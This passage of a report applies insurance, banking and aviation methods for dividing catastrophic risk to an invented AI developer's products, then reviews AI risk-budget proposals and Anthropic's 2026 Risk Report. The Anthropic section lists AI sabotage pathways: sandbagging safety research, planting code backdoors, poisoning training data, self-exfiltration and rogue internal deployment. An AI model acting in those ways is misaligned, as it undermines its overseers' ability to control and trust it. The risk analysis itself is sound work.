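| API, chat, internal | 20 | 60 | 45 |
| API, internal, chat | 20 | 60 | 45 |
| Internal, chat, API | 20 | 50 | 55 |
| Internal, API, chat | 20 | 50 | 55 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **21.7** | **54.2** | **49.2** |

The API agents have the largest Shapley value, whereas the internal agents had the largest Euler contribution, 55 billion against 50 billion. The two methods differ in how they treat the API agents' own failure, which costs 20 billion. The Euler method excludes it because the internal agents' 50-billion failure displaces it from the whole company's worst 0.2% of years. The Shapley value includes it because it also averages over groups without the internal agents, and the failure is among the worst years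 of any such group. The API agents have the largest Shapley value at every confidence level, so a manager could not change the ranking by arguing for a different level.

A unit's incremental contribution is the amount it adds to the total when it is added last. These contributions are 20, 50 and 45 billion, which leaves 10 billion unassigned. The Shapley value distributes this remainder among the units.

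Shapley values are a poor guide to expansion, however. They give the internal agents almost the same charge as scaled-up incremental contributions do, so management would make the same mistake of expanding those agents.

Shapley values also take a lot of work to calculate. Three units form seven groups, but ten form 1,023 and twenty form more than a million, and the developer has to estimate the risk of each group as if it were a separate company. Mango describes two shortcuts from John Major. One is to use a random sample of the orders. The other is to average only what a unit adds when it comes first and when it comes last, which gives the invented developer 22.5, 55 and 50 billion. These figures are close to the Shapley values but add up to 127.5 billion, so the developer would have to scale them down.

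Another method used for insurers needs only the company's own distribution of losses. *The Marginal Cost of Risk in a Multi-Period Risk Model* (Bauer and Zanjani, 2013) describes Bodoff's proposal to divide capital layer by layer, because capital pays for moderate losses as well as extreme ones. Suppose the invented developer had to hold 125 billion. Any of the four failures would use up the first 10 billion, so the units split that layer according to their average share of the losses in all four. Only the shared flaw would reach the last 75 billion, of which chat would bear 20%, the API agents 50% and the internal agents 30%. Over all the layers, chat gets 23.1 billion, the API agents 55.9 billion and the internal agents 46.0 billion. The ranking is the same as under Shapley, but the developer does not have to imagine itself without one or more of its products.

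### Failures that need two units, and failures that need only one

So far, each unit has had its own losses, and the company's loss has been their sum. Some catastrophes do not divide that way. Suppose an attack that costs 100 billion succeeds only if an internal agent leaks a password and a customer's agent then uses it. Removing either unit prevents the whole loss, so each has an incremental contribution of 100 billion, and the two contributions add up to twice the total. (Tasche's result that they never exceed the total does not apply, because the units are riskier together than the sum of their separate risks, which is zero.)

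Suppose instead that a terrorist could get the same instructions for making a pathogen from either chat or the API agents. Removing only one product would not prevent the loss of 100 billion, because he would use the other. Each product's incremental contribution is therefore zero, and neither appears responsible for the loss.

The Shapley value is 50 billion for each unit in both cases. If both units are necessary, the second one added adds the whole loss, and if either is sufficient, the first one does. Each unit comes first in half of the possible orders and second in the other half.

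That is a sensible way to divide a bill, but it doesn't show what the developer most needs to know about safety, which is whether fixing one unit is enough. In the password case, both units are necessary, so the developer can prevent the attack by fixing whichever is cheaper to fix. In the pathogen case, either unit is sufficient, so the developer has to pay to fix both. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility distinguishes the cases because it is 1 for each unit in the first and 1/2 for each in the second.

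The Shapley value is more informative when the units have different roles. Suppose only an internal agent can leak the password, but either chat or the API agents could use it. The internal agents add the whole loss unless they are the first unit added, so their share is two-thirds, or 66.7 billion. Chat and the API agents get 16.7 billion each, although their incremental contributions are zero because either could use the password without the other.

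Reorganising teams can also change the shares. In the first password example, suppose the developer splits the internal agents between two teams, and the attack needs a mistake by an agent from each team and by a customer's agent. Each of the three groups then gets a third of the loss, so the share of the customers' agents falls from 50 to 33.3 billion, although the danger is the same. Shapley values allow this kind of change, which Kalkbrener's linearity axiom rules out, so a developer that uses them should settle its list of units before it calculates them.

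### When units would do better apart

Denault used game theory to ask which allocations of risk a company's units could all accept. The shares should add up to the company's total risk, and units that add the same risk to every group of other units should get the same share. A unit whose loss is certain should get a share equal to that loss. No group's combined share should exceed the risk it would have as a separate company. Denault called this last condition "no undercut", and game theorists call the set of allocations that meet it the core.

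The invented developer's Shapley values are in the core, but Shapley values sometimes fall outside it. For example, an insurer might have one account in California and two in Florida. Each year there is a 0.1% chance of an earthquake that costs the California account 10 million dollars, and a 0.1% chance of a hurricane that costs each Florida account 10 million. The two disasters never happen in the same year. The insurer measures risk by the average loss in the worst 0.1% of years, which is 20 million.

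The Shapley values are 3.3 million for California and 8.3 million for each Florida account. California and one Florida account together pay 11.7 million, but they would never lose more than 10 million between them in a year, so they would be better off leaving as a pair. In the only allocation in the core, California pays nothing and each Florida account pays 10 million.

Csóka and Pintér (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. No method can guarantee both an allocation in the core and strong monotonicity for every coherent risk measure, a class that includes expected shortfall. Strong monotonicity means that a unit's share does not rise if the risk it adds to each group it could join falls or stays the same. The Shapley value has this property but can fall outside the core.

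For an AI developer, strong monotonicity seems the more valuable of the two. A chat team cannot easily leave and take the shared model with it, so the threat of leaving matters less than it would for an insurance customer. But a team that makes its product safer and is then assigned more risk has a legitimate complaint.

### Risk that does not grow in proportion

Denault's main result concerns a different rule, the Aumann-Shapley value, which allows fractions of units to join a group. Imagine the company growing from nothing to its present size, with all its units growing in step. Each unit pays for the rate at which it adds risk along the way:

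φᵢ = ∫ ∂f/∂uᵢ (γ, …, γ) dγ, with γ running from 0 to 1.

Here f is the company's risk when each unit i has size uᵢ, and γ is the company's size as a fraction of its present size. If risk is proportional to the company's size, the rates are the same at every γ, and the result is the Euler contribution. Otherwise, the Euler contributions do not add up to the total risk, but the Aumann-Shapley values still do, as long as risk starts at zero and grows smoothly.

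For example, suppose agents can set one another off, so that risk grows with the square of their number. Customers run 3,000 agents and the developer runs 1,000. Counting in thousands, total risk is 4², or 16. At the present size, risk rises at a rate of 8 per thousand agents added. Applying that rate to every agent assigns 24 to the customers' agents and 8 to the developer's, which together are twice the total risk. The rate was lower when the company was smaller, and was 4 at half the present size. If both groups grew in proportion from zero, the rate also averaged 4 over the company's growth. Using that average assigns 12 to the customers' agents and 4 to the developer's, which add up to 16.

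Both groups are assigned more risk than their stand-alone risks of 9 and 1, so each would look safer if the developer measured it separately. Bauer and Zanjani report a related result from Tsanakas, that a company can benefit from splitting its portfolio endlessly under some risk measures without proportional scaling. A developer that measured its agents in small groups could report a low total without making anyone safer.

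The Aumann-Shapley value cannot assign a risk that appears all at once. In the earlier example of stolen model weights, 30 of the 125 billion did not depend on how many internal agents the developer ran. Even a tiny version of the company would carry that 30 billion, so growth never adds it and no unit is assigned any of it. The ordinary Shapley value does assign the 30 billion, because it adds each unit whole.

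### Dividing the risk of a banking system

After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators wanted to know how much each bank endangered the others. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, treated a banking system as one portfolio and calculated a Shapley value for each bank. In their model, a bank fails when its assets fall below a threshold, causing a loss equal to 55% of its liabilities. The value of its assets depends partly on a factor common to all banks and partly on a factor specific to that bank. The banking systems are hypothetical, but their risks roughly match estimates for 65 large banks at the end of 2007. An earlier paper, *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009), illustrated the method on a sample of real international banks.

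The paper distinguishes a bank's contribution to risk from its participation in crises. Contribution is the Shapley value described above, which assesses each group of banks by that group's own worst outcomes. Participation is a bank's average loss in the worst outcomes of the whole system. For the invented developer, the Shapley values measure contribution, and the Euler contributions measure participation.

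The participation method and the Shapley value can divide risk very differently when the measure is value at risk. In one example, five small banks each make up 7% of the system and five large banks each make up 13%. With fairly low correlation between the banks, the 99.9% value at risk equals the loss from two large banks failing, so the participation method assigns all the risk to the large banks. With higher correlation, it equals the loss from four small banks failing, so the method assigns all the risk to the small banks. The Shapley value assigns the large banks a combined 66% of the risk in the first case and 72% in the second, which is much more believable.

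Tarashev and colleagues recommend participation for pricing insurance against a crisis, because it measures what the insurer would expect to pay out for each bank. They recommend contribution for rules meant to reduce the risk of a crisis. An AI developer that buys insurance for its worst years and also sets limits for its products might therefore need both measures.

Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016), in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value*, prove that a bank's contribution to the system's risk grows faster than its size, other things being equal. In a system with three large banks and five small ones, a large bank is 11% bigger than a small one but has a 25% larger share of the risk. When there are so many small banks that a large one is more than five times as big as a small one, its share is about 18 times as large. Banks that are more exposed to the common factor also contribute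 more, because they are more likely to fail together with others.

Giving every unit the same limit on its contribution to total risk can require more capital than necessary. In one simulation, the banks differed only in their exposure to the common factor. Giving every bank the same probability of failure required capital equal to 4% of the system's assets, while equalizing their contributions, measured by Shapley values, achieved the same total risk with 3.8%. But in a second simulation, where the more exposed banks were also smaller, equalizing Shapley values took 4.6%, compared with 4.4% for equal failure probabilities and 4.3% for the allocation that required the least capital.

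Regulators who are unsure which model of risk is right can use the fourth axiom to average the shares from several models. The averaged shares add up to the average of the models' totals, but that figure can be too low. Suppose the invented developer gives equal weight to its original estimates and to a model in which the shared flaw has a 1% chance instead of 0.1%. Expected shortfall is 125 billion under the first and 200 billion under the second, so the average is 162.5 billion. But giving the two models equal weight implies a 0.55% chance of the flaw. The flaw then accounts for all of the worst 0.2% of years, and expected shortfall is 200 billion.

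The model also leaves out losses that spread from one bank to another, which Tarashev and colleagues acknowledge are likely to matter. If losses spread, a bank's losses depend on which other banks are present, and the risk of a group is much harder to estimate. The same would be true of AI agents that can trigger failures in one another.

### Whether insurers need to allocate capital at all

Some economists think insurers don't need to divide their capital among lines of insurance. Myers and Read, in *Capital Allocation for Insurance Companies*, used option pricing to work out how much capital each line needs, and proposed using the result to set prices. Gründl and Schmeiser (2007), in *Capital Allocation for Insurance Companies—What Good Is It?*, replied that in Myers and Read's model an insurer can set prices without dividing its capital. They added that if holding capital brings extra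 costs, the proposed method may produce the wrong prices.

In a perfect financial market, the fair price of a policy is the market value of the claims the insurer will actually pay. The insurer's total capital affects that price, because an insurer with too little capital may go bankrupt and leave claims unpaid, but setting the price doesn't require dividing that capital among policies. Deciding whether to close a line of business doesn't require it either, because the insurer can compare the value of the whole company with and without that line.

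Bauer and Zanjani reply that real insurers have costs that the perfect market leaves out. Hurricane losses are mostly unrelated to the stock market, so according to basic financial theory the owners of a company that insures against them should accept about the return on a safe government bond. In practice these companies aim for a much higher return. The difference is a cost that the company has to recover from its lines of business, as it does the rent on its head office. On this view, insurers allocate the cost of capital, while the capital itself stays in one pool that can pay any claim.

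They acknowledge limits to their defence. Allocation gives correct prices only if the company has chosen the right risk measure, and in their model it fails, except in special cases, once a company can raise new money in later years. They find that allocation can still give correct prices if the calculation includes all the money the company could draw on, even money it has not yet raised, and the damage that losses would do to its future business. They also tested allocation methods on 50,000 simulated outcomes from a catastrophe reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, and found that methods based on the tail of the distribution were rather unstable.

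Mango later moved away from allocation too. In 2004 he won an actuarial prize for a method of pricing reinsurance without it (*ERC's Mango Wins CAS Prize for Paper on Reinsurance Pricing*, Insurance Journal, 2004).

Gründl and Schmeiser's objection is stronger for an AI developer than for an insurer. An insurer's owners demand a return on the capital they put at risk, so there is a cost to divide. A developer may pay nothing for endangering the public, in which case there is no cost to divide unless its management, a liability insurer or a regulator creates one. Many of a developer's decisions also don't need an allocation. For example, whether to withdraw the API agents depends on their incremental contribution, not on whether their share of the total is 50 billion or 54.2 billion.

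## Risk budgets set from the top: aircraft certification and proposals for AI

Banks and insurers estimate the risk of the business they already have and then divide it. Aircraft regulators instead start by deciding how often failures of an aircraft's systems may cause a disaster, then divide that rate into limits that a manufacturer must meet before the aircraft carries passengers. A total limit divided in advance like this is a risk budget, and several proposals for AI copy the idea.

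### One in a billion

*System Design and Analysis*, published by the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a body of European regulators, bases the calculation on the accident record. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours, and problems with the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of them. The regulators thought it reasonable that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of one serious accident caused by system problems per ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

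A manufacturer could not tell whether a design met this limit until it had analysed all the aircraft's systems together. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all steering, regardless of which parts cause it by failing. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among 100 conditions gives each a limit of 10⁻⁹, or one per billion flight hours.

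JAA describes the assumption of 100 failure conditions as made "arbitrarily", and the number does not come from a count on real aircraft. The justification is practical, since a fixed limit for each condition lets engineers check one at a time. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total risk. If most conditions fall well below their limits, an aircraft can have more than 100 without exceeding that total.

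Sources also differ on whether the total limit was meant to make aircraft safer. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it was, because aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents per ten million hours and the limit allowed one. According to the European text, the same limit only keeps new aircraft as safe as the old ones.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), keeps the limit "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. A calculated probability up to three times higher can still pass. If all 100 conditions had probabilities that high, the total would be three accidents per ten million hours.

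The FAA describes an acceptable catastrophic condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the entire service life of all aircraft of a type. This is plausible for a single condition, since one at the maximum allowed probability has about a 10% chance of ever occurring if the type flies a total of 100 million hours. But 100 such conditions would together cause about ten accidents.

Campos and colleagues give one per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of continuous flying, as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in aviation. That figure is the limit for a single failure condition. The European target for all of an aircraft's systems together is 100 times looser, or about once in 1,142 years.

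An hourly limit would also suit AI poorly, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. A million agents running around the clock accumulate 8.76 billion agent-hours in a year. At one catastrophe per billion agent-hours, they would cause almost nine a year on average. A developer would do better to set a yearly limit for all the copies together.

### Why the parts must fail independently

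The 100 limits can be added up even if the conditions are closely connected, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Independence does matter when calculating the chance of a single condition. Regulators do not generally accept that any single part is reliable enough to meet the limit, so designers use backups. If two hydraulic systems each fail on one flight in 100,000, and they fail independently, both will fail on one flight in ten billion. If one fire can destroy both, they will fail together much more often than that.

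JAA therefore tells designers to assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the aircraft could still land. It also tells them to keep systems apart and look for events that could disable several at once, such as fires, bursting engine parts and human errors. Even a long record without failures "can never be enough" to show that a single dangerous failure is acceptably unlikely.

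The invented developer would fail this test because the flaw in its shared model is a single fault that causes a catastrophe by itself. Under the aviation rule, the flaw would be unacceptable even if its probability were far below 0.1%.

The FAA also restricts how a design may meet the one-in-a-billion limit. In one of its examples, a fault in one part can stay hidden for up to 1,000 hours, and an accident happens only if another part then fails. The two failures coincide less than once in a billion flight hours. The design is still unacceptable because the hidden fault has a 0.4% chance of being present, and the FAA allows only 0.1%. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule for safeguards it rarely tests, such as a monitor that should stop a misbehaving agent but might have been broken for months.

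Other parts of aviation practice are harder to transfer. The JAA does not apply its numerical method directly to software, because engineers cannot assess the number or kind of errors that remain after testing. The FAA instead lets manufacturers of complex systems rely on a disciplined development process, with more rigour where an error would have worse consequences. The European text also excludes sabotage from the external events it considers. Both limits matter for AI, because a model is software and much of the concern about it is that people will use it to do harm. Aviation practice therefore supports avoiding single points of failure more strongly than it supports assigning a model a probability such as 10⁻⁹.

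### An equal split for the invented developer

Suppose the invented developer's board decides to accept one catastrophe in 1,000 years, or 0.1% a year, and divides this equally among the four kinds of failure, so that each gets 0.025%. Chat's own failure, now at 0.4%, would have to become 16 times rarer, and the API agents' own failure 12 times rarer. The internal agents' own failure and the shared flaw would only have to become four times rarer. The failure that does the least damage would therefore need the largest reduction. Aircraft designers avoid this problem because all 100 conditions have roughly the same result, the loss of the aircraft.

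The board could instead divide expected loss. If it wanted to halve the total from 0.35 to 0.175 billion dollars a year, the limit for each kind of failure would be about 0.044 billion. The expected loss from Chat's own failure, 0.04 billion, is already below that limit. The expected loss from the shared flaw, 0.20 billion, would have to fall by 78%.

In both versions the shared flaw has its own limit, so the developer would have to make someone responsible for it, probably the team that trains the model. If the board wanted to give limits to products instead, it could cap each product's stand-alone risk. If the caps add up to the company's limit and every product stays within its cap, the company stays within its limit too, because expected shortfall is sub-additive. This holds as long as the company's loss is the sum of its products' losses.

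At the 99.8% level, the products' stand-alone risks add up to 140 billion, while the company's total risk is 125 billion. If the board set a company limit of 130 billion and divided it into caps, the company would have to cut 10 billion of stand-alone risk from its products even though it was already within its limit. The caps would also not cover an attack that needs two products, like the one with the leaked password, because neither product has any stand-alone risk from it.

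### Fussell-Vesely importance

Engineers who have estimated the risk of a whole system often want to know which parts matter most. One common answer is the Fussell-Vesely importance of a part, which is the fraction of total risk that comes from scenarios involving that part:

FVᵢ = (risk from all scenarios that involve part i) / (total risk).

For an aircraft system, each scenario is a minimal cut set, a combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident only if none is left out. The FAA gives an example with ten possible failures and seven such combinations, whose probabilities add up to about 2.23 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. One hidden fault appears in two of the combinations, which together have a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, so its importance is 49%. The importances of all ten failures add up to 204% because every combination contains at least two failures and counts towards each of them.

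The same thing happens with the invented developer, because the shared flaw counts in full towards all three units.

| Unit | Expected loss from scenarios involving the unit ($bn a year) | Fussell-Vesely importance | Unit's own share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.24 | 69% | 23% |
| API agents | 0.26 | 74% | 46% |
| Internal agents | 0.25 | 71% | 31% |
| **Sum** | **0.75** | **214%** | **100%** |

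Fussell-Vesely importance therefore does not divide the risk among the units. Scaling the figures down so they sum to 100% would give chat 32% of the budget, the API agents 35% and the internal agents 33%. These shares are almost equal, although the API agents account for twice as much expected loss as chat.

In the aircraft example, a part's importance also shows how much risk would disappear if that part never failed, because an accident needs every failure in the combination. This is not true of the invented developer's products. Making chat perfectly safe would remove only 23% of the expected loss, since the shared flaw would still do harm through the other two units. The measure works better if the developer applies it to causes. Eliminating the shared flaw would remove 57% of the expected loss, which equals the flaw's importance.

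### Five proposals for AI

At least five proposals adapt risk budgets or capital rules to AI. Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, propose a budget for capabilities. Banerjee and Raju divide risk among data, hardware and models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* scores deployments by "effective compute-at-risk".

The other two are less formal. The Delegation Risk Framework is a website that sets out a way to pass a risk budget down through an organisation. According to its *About This Site* page, Ozzie Gooen was the main author and produced it over a few days with substantial help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The site carries a warning that its contents are exploratory and some details may be wrong. Peter Chatwell, a former investment bank trader who now researches explainable AI, proposed in 2026 that developers hold financial reserves in proportion to their revenue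 from tokens, the small pieces of text they charge customers for.

| Proposal | Rule | What receives a share or score | Main inputs | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability budget | Divide a risk tolerance by expert judgement | Capabilities, such as coding | Risk models, capability tests, safeguard tests | Fictional example |
| Data, hardware and models | R ≈ R_data + R_hardware + R_models, with a limit on each | Components of one AI system | The system's observed behaviour, past cases with known causes | Proofs and an illustrative example |
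| Effective compute-at-risk | Compute × autonomy × reach | A deployment | Training compute and two ratings from 0 to 1 | Hypothetical example |
| Budget cascade | Euler contributions in principle | Divisions, teams and components | A limit on yearly harm in dollars | Illustrative figures |
| Token reserve | Reserve rate × token revenue | A model | Revenue, capability, testing and formal proofs | Illustrative rates |

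None of the five appears to have been through a trial on a developer's own risk data.

Campos and colleagues would ideally have regulators set the total risk society will tolerate. The developer would then divide this budget among its models' capabilities. If it wants to improve their coding, for example, it might reserve more of the budget for the risk of cyberattacks. Experts would guide the split, considering each capability's benefits and the company's priorities, but the proposal gives no formula for it.

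The developer then translates each share into two thresholds, one for a model's capability and one for the safeguards that capability requires. In the fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must have a certain level of protection against theft. The aim is to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the safeguards fall short, the developer must stop development until they improve.

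Thresholds make the budget usable because an engineer can measure a test score but cannot directly measure a 1% chance of disaster. The weak point is the link between the score and the risk, which Campos and colleagues admit is still hard to establish. SaferAI built quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks to try to establish this link.

Their suggested risk register has another gap, since it records only the riskiest model's level for each risk. Suppose a developer has five models, each with a 0.9% yearly chance of causing the same kind of disaster. The register would show 0.9%, within a limit of 1%, but the yearly chance that at least one model caused a disaster could be as high as 4.5%.

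**Data, hardware and models.** Banerjee and Raju propose a monitor that observes only an AI system's inputs and behaviour. The monitor predicts the system's behaviour and, when a prediction is wrong, estimates whether the data, the hardware or the model is the likely source of risk. It can then intervene, for example by restricting the system's data or computing power. The monitor can learn which behaviour indicates which source from a database, small at first, of cases with known causes.

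Separate limits can require action even when the total risk is acceptable. Suppose the limits are 10 for data, 10 for hardware and 15 for models, and the estimated risks are 12, 5 and 10. The total is 27, below the combined limit of 35, but data is over its own limit, so the monitor would have to intervene. A developer could avoid this by moving unused budget between components, though it would then have to check the total again after each transfer.

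The main weakness is that the monitor cannot observe the risk of any component directly. The proposal's guarantees about actual risk hold only if the monitor's estimates are well calibrated, which is the hardest part to achieve. Because the proposal divides risk by model, the manager of the chat product also could not use it to find that product's share.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* calculates the effective compute-at-risk of a hypothetical Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside a company. Developing it took 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. Its autonomy rating is 0.70, because it has many tools but cannot release code by itself. Its reach rating is only 0.15, but this is higher than an isolated system's because the model's work feeds into software used by the company's products. Multiplying these three numbers gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵.

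The company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the proposal uses the highest plausible ratings, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. This raises the score to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier, so withholding information can put a developer's model in a stricter tier.

That tier requires 1,000 weighted hours of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Model X has had 1,680 hours, but these amount to only 588 weighted hours because testing by people who work for the company or have limited access counts for less. The model also falls short on a measure of how consistently it behaves safely. The company would have to suspend the model's connection to its products until an independent audit.

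The ratings are relative to the rest of the industry, which is a problem for a developer that wants to track its own risk. If a competitor built a system with twice as much autonomy as the current leader, Model X's rating would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its score would halve, although the model would be just as dangerous as before. The paper uses relative ratings because it is meant for monitoring the whole industry.

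The scores could also misdirect a budget if a developer used them to divide risk among products, which the paper does not propose. Suppose the invented developer rated its units as follows:

- Chat has an autonomy of 0.2 and a reach of 1.
- The API agents have an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.6.
- The internal agents have an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.1.

All three deployments use the same model, so compute cancels out and their shares are 26%, 62% and 12%. But the internal agents account for 44% of the developer's expected shortfall at the 99.8% level, because they could do a lot of damage from inside the company despite their low reach.

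Developers would also have an incentive to choose favourable ratings. The paper proposes standard rating tables, audits, and publication of both the company's score and the standard score. It acknowledges that the method could still give false assurance because its inputs are estimates.

In an example from the Delegation Risk Framework's *Euler Allocation*, a board allows 10 million dollars of harm a year. It gives 4 million to research, 4 million to engineering and 2 million to operations. Engineering gives 2 million of its share to its code-generation team. The program that writes the code gets 800,000 dollars of that, and the rest is divided among a coordinator, a verifier and a human approval step.

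The amounts add up, but the page does not calculate them as Euler contributions. Doing so would require an estimate of how each part's losses relate to the total, and the example contains only round numbers. The page says that AI still lacks a risk measure with the mathematical properties Euler's method needs.

Delegation Risk Framework's *Exposure Cascade* describes another version, in which each level of a company keeps part of a $5 million budget and passes on the rest. After an incident, the company cuts its employees' share from $600,000 to $200,000, which the page describes as a 67% reduction in risk. But the board's budget is still $5 million, so the company has only moved permitted risk from employees to more senior staff.

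Because the budget limits expected harm, it treats a disaster that loses 200 billion dollars once in 40,000 years the same as a loss of 5 million dollars every year. Staff could check the yearly loss against the company's accounts, but no company has enough history to check the rate of the disaster. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting* likewise identifies verification as the area where AI safety is weakest compared with industries that already use risk budgets.

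Chatwell suggests a token reserve of 1–3% of token revenue for specialised models with formally verified limits on their output. The rate rises to 5–10% for general models that have passed outside testing, and to 20–35% or more for powerful, autonomous models whose reasoning nobody can verify. The higher rates would make unverified models less profitable and give companies a financial reason to make them safer.

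Revenue is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, however. A developer's internal agents bring in no token revenue, so they would require no reserve, even if they ran on its most dangerous model. Halving the price of tokens would halve the reserve if usage stayed the same. If usage doubled in response, the reserve would not change, even though the risk might rise. The reserve could also be far too small. If the invented developer earned $20 billion a year from tokens, a 35% rate would produce $7 billion, compared with a loss of $200 billion from the shared flaw.

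One reader objected that banks hold capital against financial losses, whereas people who worry about AI mainly fear extinction and lost livelihoods. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial harms matter more, but argued that money is the tool available to policymakers. He preferred reserves to fines because he doubted that companies would set money aside for fines.

### Dividing by capability or by product

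A budget for capabilities and a budget for products support different decisions. Suppose the invented developer's expected loss breaks down as follows, in billions of dollars a year. The columns show the kinds of harm that dangerous capabilities could cause.

| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | **0.08** |
| API agents | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 | **0.16** |
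| Internal agents | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.08 | **0.11** |
| **Total** | **0.16** | **0.08** | **0.11** | **0.35** |

The manager of the API agents is responsible for a row. He can screen customers, watch for suspicious use, restrict the agents' tools or withdraw the product, but he probably cannot change what the model knows. The head of training can work on a column, for example by making the model worse at planning cyberattacks, which would lower that risk across all three products, but she may have no say in who gets access to them.

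With both divisions, the developer can see that cyberattacks through the API agents account for 0.11 billion, almost a third of the total. The row and column totals alone don't show this. But the developer has to estimate nine numbers instead of three, with even less evidence for each.

Capabilities are also harder to separate than kinds of harm. Coding skill could contribute to cyberattacks and to an agent's escape from human control, and planning skill could contribute to all three harms. If each capability counted in full towards every harm it helped to cause, the shares would add up to more than 100%, as Fussell-Vesely importances do. A capability budget therefore needs a rule for dividing a harm among capabilities when several are necessary to cause it.

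Each kind of budget can also miss an increase in risk. If the developer launches a fourth product on the same model, more people can misuse the model, but a capability budget may show no change because the model's test scores stay the same. If the developer switches to a more capable model, the risk of every product may rise at once. Under a product budget, each manager might see a small increase within the product's limit, and nobody would have to decide whether the new model was worth the combined increase.

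## Anthropic's company-wide risk reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published reports that attempt to assess the catastrophic risk the company as a whole poses. Assessing this total is the first step in dividing it among the company's products, though the reports do not appear to divide it numerically.

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally. Its other safety documents usually cover one model, such as the system card it publishes with each release or the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which deals only with Claude Mythos Preview. The ratings in the *Risk Report* describe the risk that remains with Anthropic's safeguards in place. Under its voluntary safety policy, Anthropic should publish a new report every three to six months, as the research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

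### The February report

Anthropic rated four kinds of catastrophic risk in February.

| Category | What could happen | Models examined | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or AI with dangerous goals uses the results | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
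| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources obtain such weapons | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time and the one its staff used most. In assessing sabotage risk, Anthropic also briefly examined a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests and Claude Gov, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

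Anthropic assessed the risk from known weapons separately for models with lighter and heavier safeguards. The lighter safeguards, called ASL-2, include training models to refuse harmful requests and letting outsiders report weaknesses to the company. The heavier safeguards, called ASL-3, add classifiers, which are programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. For ASL-3 models, Anthropic also vets users who are exempt from the classifiers and protects the models' weights more strongly against theft. Opus 4.6 was the most capable model with ASL-3 safeguards, and Sonnet 4, which knows noticeably less biology and chemistry, was the most capable with only ASL-2.

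Examining the most capable model in each group is an efficient way to check that no single model is too dangerous. But like the risk register that Campos and colleagues propose, it doesn't show the risk of the whole group.

Anthropic broke the sabotage risk down further, into eight pathways:

1. Diffuse sandbagging on safety research, where sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can
2. Targeted sabotage of safety research
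3. Backdoors in code that would help future misaligned models
4. Poisoning the training data of future models
5. Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the company and operates on its own
6. A persistent rogue deployment inside the company
7. Sabotage of research at other large AI developers
8. Sabotage of decisions in major governments

This list comes closest to a division by deployment. Pathways 1 to 6 mostly concern Anthropic's own use of its models, while 7 and 8 concern use by its customers. But Anthropic did not quantify the risk from any pathway, and acknowledged that it knew less about how outsiders use its models than about how its own staff do.

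### Why the ratings do not add up to a total

The February categories overlap because Anthropic measured the harm of sabotage by how much it would raise the chance of other catastrophes. In its example, if AI models make those catastrophes 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage is about half the expected harm from the catastrophes. Suppose the other catastrophes have an expected harm of $10 billion a year, and there is a 2% chance of sabotage that would raise this by half. Sabotage then adds $100 million a year. If the $10 billion estimate already includes the possibility of sabotage, adding the $100 million counts the same harm twice.

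The ratings could not be added up even without this overlap. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says that its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February ratings are words. If "very low" meant a yearly chance of catastrophe below 0.1% and "low" meant 0.1% to 1%, three ratings of very low and one of low could add up to anything from 0.1% to 1.3%. The company's total risk could therefore exceed the "low" range even though no single category did.

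Such ratings also cannot support limits for products, because a product's risk could rise ninefold, from 0.01% to 0.09%, without changing its rating.

Even from ratings given in words, we can infer that if one category's risk is low, the whole company's risk is low or higher, because a sum of risks cannot be smaller than its largest part. In February, Anthropic summarized the risks as low in each category and said that its activities passed a cost-benefit test for society.

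### METR's review of the section on automated research

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February section on automated research using some material that Anthropic had not made public. Anthropic had claimed that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of the review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

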